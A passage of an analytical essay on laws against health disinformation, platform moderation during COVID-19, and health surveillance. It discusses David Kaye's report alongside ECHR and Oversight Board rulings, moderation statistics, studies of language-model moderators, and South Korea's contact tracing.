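The Court also gave weight to her small audience and the fact that another user had promptly contradicted her. She was not a journalist and did not claim authority on the pandemic, so it would be unreasonable to hold her to the media's fact-checking standards. Even the minimum fine was a significant burden for a small business owner and could deter other people from speaking.

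The Court treated the comments as criticism of official secrecy. That is a generous reading, since she had flatly stated that the region had no reported cases, and the Russian government had argued that she was asserting facts. But the ruling depends on the Russian courts' failure to show that she had lied and that the lie was dangerous, not on whether she was right.

This leaves open whether a state may punish false statements about health if its courts apply the law carefully. De Naeyer (2025), in *Avagyan v. Russia*, points out that the judges objected to how the Russian courts applied the offence, not to the offence itself, so laws aimed only at the most serious disinformation may survive future challenges. Kaye would probably have objected earlier, at the legality stage.

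Three of the seven judges went further in a separate opinion. They wrote that state authorities should not act as "arbiters of 'truth'" in public debate, and doubted that punishing "untrue" statements could ever be a legitimate aim, even to protect health. Yet they would let states act against deliberate campaigns that directly threaten public safety, such as malicious instructions about fake cures. To do that, a state must decide that the cure is fake, so these judges face the same difficulty as Kaye does with his exception for fraud.

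De Naeyer compares the ruling with *Bielau v. Austria* (2024), in which the Court upheld a suspended disciplinary fine on a doctor who had published anti-vaccine material on his professional website. The Court distinguished the cases by the speakers' status. De Naeyer adds that the doctor was contradicting well-established evidence in 2016, whereas Avagyan was writing about a new virus when even official advice changed quickly. This second difference seems more important to me, since early in an epidemic an expert can also be right when the official view is wrong.

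Avagyan is unlikely to receive the roughly 12,400 euros that the Court awarded her, because Russia left the Convention system in 2022. De Naeyer suggests that this made the case a low-risk opportunity for the Court to try out new reasoning. When she wrote, cases were pending from Latvia and Bulgaria, which are still bound by the Court's judgments.

### The case for restricting falsehoods

Ethiopia defended its new law on hate speech and disinformation when the Human Rights Council debated Kaye's work on 10 July 2020. According to UN Geneva, the Ethiopian delegation said that hate speech and disinformation had led to conflict and displacement, and that the government had consulted the public three times before enacting the law. It also said Ethiopia had released journalists and opposition figures and unblocked more than 246 websites and television channels.

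This is a stronger defence than a general appeal to public order. A false rumour is more dangerous in a country with recent political violence, and Kaye had said that the government's early reforms deserved support. But *Covid-19 emergency laws spell disaster for press freedom* says the Ethiopian definition is so broad that the authorities could declare any information false. Kaye told the Council that states must prohibit online hate speech by law, but should do so cautiously. Ethiopia could therefore prosecute incitement without a general offence of disinformation.

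Several other speakers warned that "fake news" could do harm. Kaye replied that governments should listen to disinformation and public fears and respond with corrections, and that penalising disinformation was not their role. He had told Goodman that laws against false information might make public fears harder to address. People who hide their rumours from the police also hide them from the health ministry. Later in the debate, some speakers argued that disinformation and hate speech caused panic, which helped terrorist groups to recruit. UN Geneva's summary of Kaye's closing remarks contains no answer to this.

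Cambodia's mission in Geneva was "utterly dismayed" and called Kaye's conclusion about the country's response to COVID-19 misleading and faulty, according to a news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2020). Even if the mission was right about Cambodia, that would not show that governments may punish false speech.

The philosopher Ben Saunders offers a more direct challenge in *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* (2023). In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended even false opinions, because the censor may be wrong and because people understand the truth better when they have to defend it. Saunders argues that these reasons hold only when people can deliberate. Mill would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would not let someone say it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Saunders thinks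 people in a pandemic may likewise be too alarmed to weigh claims about vaccines calmly, and that even if people eventually accept the truth, some will die in the meantime. On this view, a temporary restriction need not be wrong in principle.

The analogy is imperfect because the speaker outside the corn dealer's house can publish the same opinion the next morning, while a general ban on vaccine falsehoods would stop people from expressing theirs anywhere until the emergency ended. A mob also disperses within hours, whereas people had months to think about COVID-19 vaccines.

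Saunders argues only that a state may have the right to censor, and says censorship would be ill-advised if it proved counterproductive, for example by reducing trust in government. Kaye accepts that health can justify some restrictions. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the practical effects of punishment, where the evidence is weakest.

Roland Pierik and Marcel Verweij also start from Mill, but reach a different conclusion about policy. In their 2024 book *Inducing Immunity*, they argue that if misinformation helps push vaccination below a safe level, a government should consider making vaccination mandatory before it restricts speech. Refusing a vaccine can expose other people to disease, so a mandate would regulate the harmful conduct while leaving people free to argue against vaccination. In *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity*, Verweij and Pierik (2026) say that proactive state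 suppression of false opinions "is never justified in a democracy".

Kraaijeveld (2026), in *Misinformation, Freedom of Expression and Mandatory Vaccination*, agrees with Verweij and Pierik about censorship but has two doubts about the alternative, mandatory vaccination. First, mandates often raise vaccination rates in the short term, but most of the studies concern children or particular groups such as health workers, and the long-term effects are unclear. Second, coercion may damage trust most where trust is already low, which is where a government is most likely to need a mandate. Verweij and Pierik reply that some hesitant parents may take a mandate as a sign that the danger is real, and that people who already trust the programme have little reason to turn against it. They accept that the long-term effect on vaccination is an empirical question.

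Their proposal protects speech by restricting another liberty, and someone who would rather have a post removed than be vaccinated could reasonably call it the more intrusive measure. It also works only against falsehoods about existing vaccines. In April 2020 there was no COVID-19 vaccine to require, and a government worried about false cures had to choose between correcting the claims and punishing the people who spread them.

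## Social media moderation and health surveillance

Social media companies dealt with false cures by deleting posts, on a far larger scale than any government prosecuted people. Facebook removed 7 million posts for false information about the virus between April and June 2020, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook removed 7 million posts in Q2 for false coronavirus information* (2020).

Article 19 binds states, not companies, so Kaye applies the softer standard of human rights due diligence to platforms. Due diligence is a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for the harm it does to people's rights. The standard comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

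Kaye writes that during a pandemic, platforms must examine how their content rules affect the rights to health and life. They should be as open as possible about those rules and consult affected communities as well as health authorities. They should also treat viewpoints equally. If a platform removes posts about an anti-lockdown march because the march would break distancing rules, it must also remove posts about a march that would break those rules for a cause its staff support. Platforms should bring human moderators back as soon as possible, because relying on software alone could damage both health and rights.

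Kaye warns that people may still distrust sound medical advice after a platform removes and then restores it, and that someone may get hurt if a platform leaves up a dangerous claim. He doesn't say what a company should do when reducing one kind of mistake means making more of the other, which was the choice companies faced when they sent their moderators home in March 2020.

### What happened when the moderators went home

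YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says the company could either remove only as much as its remaining reviewers could check, leaving some harmful videos up, or let its software remove more, knowing that some of those videos would not break its rules. YouTube chose the software and knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. Facebook's results were more mixed. The table uses the two companies' published figures, taken from YouTube itself, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020) and an analysis by the digital rights group EFF.

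| Measure | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury posts | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury posts | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
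| Facebook: "terrorism" posts later restored | 199,200 | 533,000 |

YouTube reversed about 161,000 removals, or 1.4 per cent of the total. The true error rate was probably higher, since users appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals. Half of the appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all removals because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Many owners may not have cared about the removals, since 42 per cent of the removed videos had never been viewed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

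Facebook also made the opposite mistake. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, and acted on fewer of them because it had fewer reviewers. The pandemic can't explain the whole decline, because the number of posts Facebook acted on had already fallen steeply by March, from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019. But better software helped it find more hate speech.

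Facebook also stopped offering most appeals. EFF found that Instagram processed no appeals from April to June, and restored 70 of the more than 380,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content. In the previous quarter, when appeals were available, it had restored 690 of about 440,000. Restorations probably fell because nobody reviewed the wrongly removed posts, rather than because the software had become much more accurate in three months.

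So Kaye was right to expect mistakes in both directions. These figures show that moderation got worse, but they don't separate out health posts, so we can't tell from them whether anyone missed medical advice as a result. YouTube was bringing more reviewers back by September, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020).

### Automated moderation in 2026

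Kaye treated the loss of human reviewers as a temporary emergency, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, now plans to rely less on them. Language models had taken over about half of its human review requests by June 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. Meta might cut human review of some kinds of content by more than 90 per cent by the end of the year. People still usually handled appeals.

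*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the new systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they should leave alone. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the average can improve while moderation in a language such as Amharic or Burmese gets worse. Meta's statement gave no breakdown by language.

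*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 language models on Reddit posts about cancer, and the two selected models each detected 98 per cent of the misinformation. Their F1 scores, which combine accuracy and completeness, were about 0.89. If those scores refer to the misinformation category, roughly 18 per cent of the posts the two models flagged were not misinformation.

False alarms matter more on a real platform, where most posts break no rule. Meta once estimated that about 0.1 per cent of American views of COVID-19 posts were of posts that violated its misinformation rules. Suppose the same share holds for posts, and a model catches 98 per cent of violating posts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 posts, it would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag 999. A platform that deleted everything the model flagged would remove about ten posts that broke no rule for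 each one that did. The model would still be very useful if a person checked the flagged posts before any were deleted.

Video is harder to moderate. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) had clinicians label 409 health claims from TikTok videos about pregnancy, and found about 30 per cent of them inaccurate. Four language models did about 15 per cent worse at finding inaccuracies in a whole video than at judging a single claim. One of the three safety filters the researchers tested classed the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

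Pandemics also make moderation harder because the rules have to change with the science. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small open models decide whether to remove or allow health claims, then gave them a policy that conflicted with their first answers. When the new policy was stricter, one model changed only 10.2 per cent of the decisions it should have changed, and the other changed 67.4 per cent. Larger models may well do better, but a company that rewrites its rules during an outbreak would need to check that its software applies them.

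### The hydroxychloroquine post

The Oversight Board's January 2021 decision *Claimed COVID cure* is the best test of Kaye's standards on a single post. In October 2020, a user in a French Facebook group with more than 500,000 members attacked the French medicines agency for refusing to authorise hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin. The user called the combination a cure and asked what society had to lose by letting doctors prescribe a "harmless drug". About 50,000 people saw the post before Facebook removed it as misinformation that contributed to imminent physical harm.

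The Oversight Board told Facebook to restore the post. It listed Kaye's pandemic report among its standards, but quoted his 2019 paper on elections when arguing that Facebook's rules were vague. Facebook had never defined "misinformation", and its COVID-19 rules were spread across several web pages that sometimes contradicted one another. One page covered claims that "could contribute" to imminent harm and another covered only claims that did, so users could not have known which rule applied.

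Removal also failed the necessity test. The Board asked why a milder measure, such as a warning label or reduced distribution, would not have been enough. Facebook answered that removal was its only measure for imminent harm, which doesn't justify using it. Facebook had not shown that the harm was imminent, either. The user wanted the government to change its policy and had not told anyone to take the drugs, which French pharmacies sold only on prescription.

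Meta's *Case on Hydroxychloroquine, Azithromycin and COVID‑19* says that the company restored the post and committed to act on six of the Board's seven recommendations. Some of those commitments were limited. The Board had asked for a full report on COVID-19 enforcement, including how many decisions software had made alone, but Meta promised only to keep publishing figures it chose itself. It took no further action on the request for milder measures where harm is possible but not imminent, saying it already used them and still considered this post an imminent danger. It argued that people who believe in a cure take fewer precautions and that one infected person can lead to thousands of infections within days. It added that French speakers live in many countries and that medicines cross borders.

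The point about borders is good, and the Board had partly conceded it. The argument about infections is less convincing because it would apply equally to any optimistic post about any treatment. But the necessity test deals poorly with harm that many posts cause together, and a platform, unlike a prosecutor, can see all those posts at once. The Board's answer, labels and reduced distribution, is sensible only if those measures work.

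### Eighty banned claims

Two years later the Board had evidence on that question, most of it discouraging. Meta had asked the Board whether it should keep removing about 80 claims, such as that vaccines cause magnetism or that nobody had died of COVID-19. Under this policy, Meta had removed 27 million posts between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal.

The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) examined the alternatives to removing posts. Independent fact-checkers never reviewed the vast majority of posts in their queue, and Meta did not let them check politicians, who were prominent sources of falsehoods. Meta could not say how much demoting a post reduced its audience. Its automatic labels, which linked to official information, had no detectable effect on whether people read or shared misinformation. The Board concluded that Meta should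 keep removing the claims while WHO's declaration of a global emergency lasted, but should begin reviewing each claim with a wider range of experts, including dissenters.

The Board cited Kaye's report several times but departed from his test in one respect. Kaye puts the burden of proof on whoever restricts speech, but the Board said it could not recommend a change partly because Meta had not done the necessary research. Meta's failure to investigate therefore helped keep the restriction in place. Meta had also ruled out different rules for different countries, and the Board called its opinion a compromise. It was concerned about people in countries with few vaccines and weak hospitals, who would suffer most if it was wrong.

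The case for regular review was strong because Meta had already had to change its position on at least two claims, one about the origin of the virus and one about its death rate. Kaye feared that governments would ban statements that may turn out to be true, and such a ban is no less harmful when a company imposes it on the advice of a health agency.

WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023. The following month, Meta stopped applying its COVID-19 misinformation rules except in countries that still had their own emergency declaration. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. YouTube removed its last separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024 but kept a general policy on medical misinformation. In September 2025, The New York Times (2025) reported that YouTube would reinstate accounts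 it had banned over the pandemic and the 2020 election.

Both companies have therefore moved towards leaving more speech up. This is closer to what Kaye wanted on removals, but not on openness or due diligence. The loss of fact-checkers also takes away one of the milder tools that the Board recommended in 2021.

### When officials ask for a removal

Kaye told platforms to talk urgently with health authorities, but he said almost nothing about what happens when those authorities ask for removals. A government order to delete a lawful post has to pass the three-part test. But if an official phones the platform and asks, there may be no law to examine and no decision for a court to review, and the user sees only that the company removed the post.

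Consultation can also look much like a request. The Oversight Board describes Meta asking a health authority whether the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks was false, and whether it could make people refuse vaccination. The authority said there was no evidence for the claim, mentioned reported cases of heart inflammation in young men, and agreed that unfounded fear could lead to refusal. The same careful answer would be harder to ignore coming from an official who also regulates the company.

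In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users argued that the Biden administration had pushed platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The US Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the government's conduct was lawful. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun before many of the government's contacts, so the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one user had shown this connection, and that officials with power over Facebook's future had coerced it through months of demands and veiled threats.

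The majority never decided whether the pressure was lawful. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously reaffirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A health agency that sees a platform spreading a lethal recipe should be able to say so. But under Barrett's reasoning, the users with the most to complain about will often be unable to prove their case, because the evidence is in private emails between the government and the company.

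In a letter to Congress in August 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that senior officials had repeatedly pressured the company to remove COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire, but that the final decisions had been Meta's own. President Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day back in office in January 2025. That October his attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Facebook had removed a group that tracked immigration agents in Chicago after her department contacted the company. She said the group endangered officers, but her party had condemned the same method of getting content removed.

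In 2023, the Board had proposed a modest remedy under which Meta would publish how many requests it received from each government agency to review posts under its health emergency policy, and how many it granted. These counts would not include threats made at press conferences or show whether Meta would have removed a post anyway. They would still give users and courts a starting point for examining government pressure, and would fill the largest gap in Kaye's advice to platforms.

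### Health surveillance and its limits

Kaye accepts that officials must trace infections, and that this means collecting data about people. His concern is that governments have long used surveillance to limit expression, and that a pandemic would give them a respectable reason to expand it. He sets out six principles, adapted from a report on surveillance that he had written in 2019:

- precise, public laws must authorise the surveillance, and the state may use it only where necessary and proportionate;
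- an independent body, preferably a court, should approve surveillance of specified individuals and limit its time, place and scope;
- officials must keep rigorous records, so that others can check what the surveillance was for;
- nobody without authorisation for public health purposes may see the personal data;
- some data, such as the content of people's messages, is off limits altogether, and nobody may reuse the rest for unrelated purposes;
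- anyone who claims that data is anonymous must be able to demonstrate it.

Excluding message content is the clearest of these and hinders contact tracing the least, since a tracer needs to know who sat near an infected person, not what they wrote to each other. Getting a court's approval first is much less practical when a tracer has to find hundreds of people before they infect others. Kaye says the law can tolerate errors and "inadvertent overreach" in a crisis, but not surveillance without oversight or limit, which suggests he might accept a quick independent check instead of a judge's approval.

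The principles are also in some tension with the WHO advice that Kaye endorses, since authorities can't correct rumours without monitoring for them. Health agencies now do this partly by collecting social media posts in bulk, a practice known as social listening. Forman (2024) argues in *Four Key Questions to Guide Human Rights–based Social Listening during Infodemics* that this violates human rights standards if agencies don't anonymise the data or if people have not knowingly agreed. Getting consent from everyone who posts in public would be almost impossible. Kaye's principles don't specify whether a public post counts as the content of a communication, and a sensible reading would exclude only private messages.

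Kaye was especially worried about private surveillance companies. Several with records of involvement in human rights abuses were reportedly trying to sell tools for tracking the virus, and he wanted strict public oversight of all of them. In the interview with Goodman, he named NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, and doubted that such companies could be trusted to promote his principles, since many were content to sell to governments that lacked the basic rule of law.

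### South Korea

Kaye's favourable example was South Korea, whose Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act lets health authorities collect extensive personal data during an epidemic and requires them to tell the public what they learn from tracing. He thought the law appeared to serve both health policy and the public's right to know, but cautioned that it was too early to judge its effect on human rights.

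Local authorities in South Korea had been publishing the movements of individual patients, often with their age and sex, and neighbours and internet users could sometimes identify them. On 9 March 2020, six weeks before the date of Kaye's report, the country's National Human Rights Commission warned that officials were disclosing more than they needed to. The disease control agency narrowed its disclosure guidelines within days. Kaye does not mention the warning or the change.

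The disclosures Kaye praised were therefore hard to reconcile with his own principles on privacy and anonymity. But officials could have met the public's interest in knowing which places to worry about by listing places and times without linking them to one patient.

A larger dispute began in May 2020, after an outbreak in nightclubs in Itaewon, a district of Seoul. The authorities obtained mobile phone records to identify more than 10,000 people who had been near the clubs, and urged them to get tested. Some of the clubs served gay customers, and many visitors feared that a test would expose them to their families and employers. The city government responded by offering anonymous tests.

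One person whose data the authorities had collected took the case to the Constitutional Court, with support from civil liberties groups. In April 2024 the Court upheld the power to collect location data, stressing that it applied temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. It dismissed the complaint about the Itaewon collection without ruling on whether that collection had gone too far.

Kaye's judgement of the law has thus held up in court, at least on location data. His principles also raise the question of whether an independent body should have approved the Itaewon search of 10,000 people's records before it took place. The anonymous tests support his broader argument better than the law does, because they let frightened people cooperate without having to trust the state with their names.
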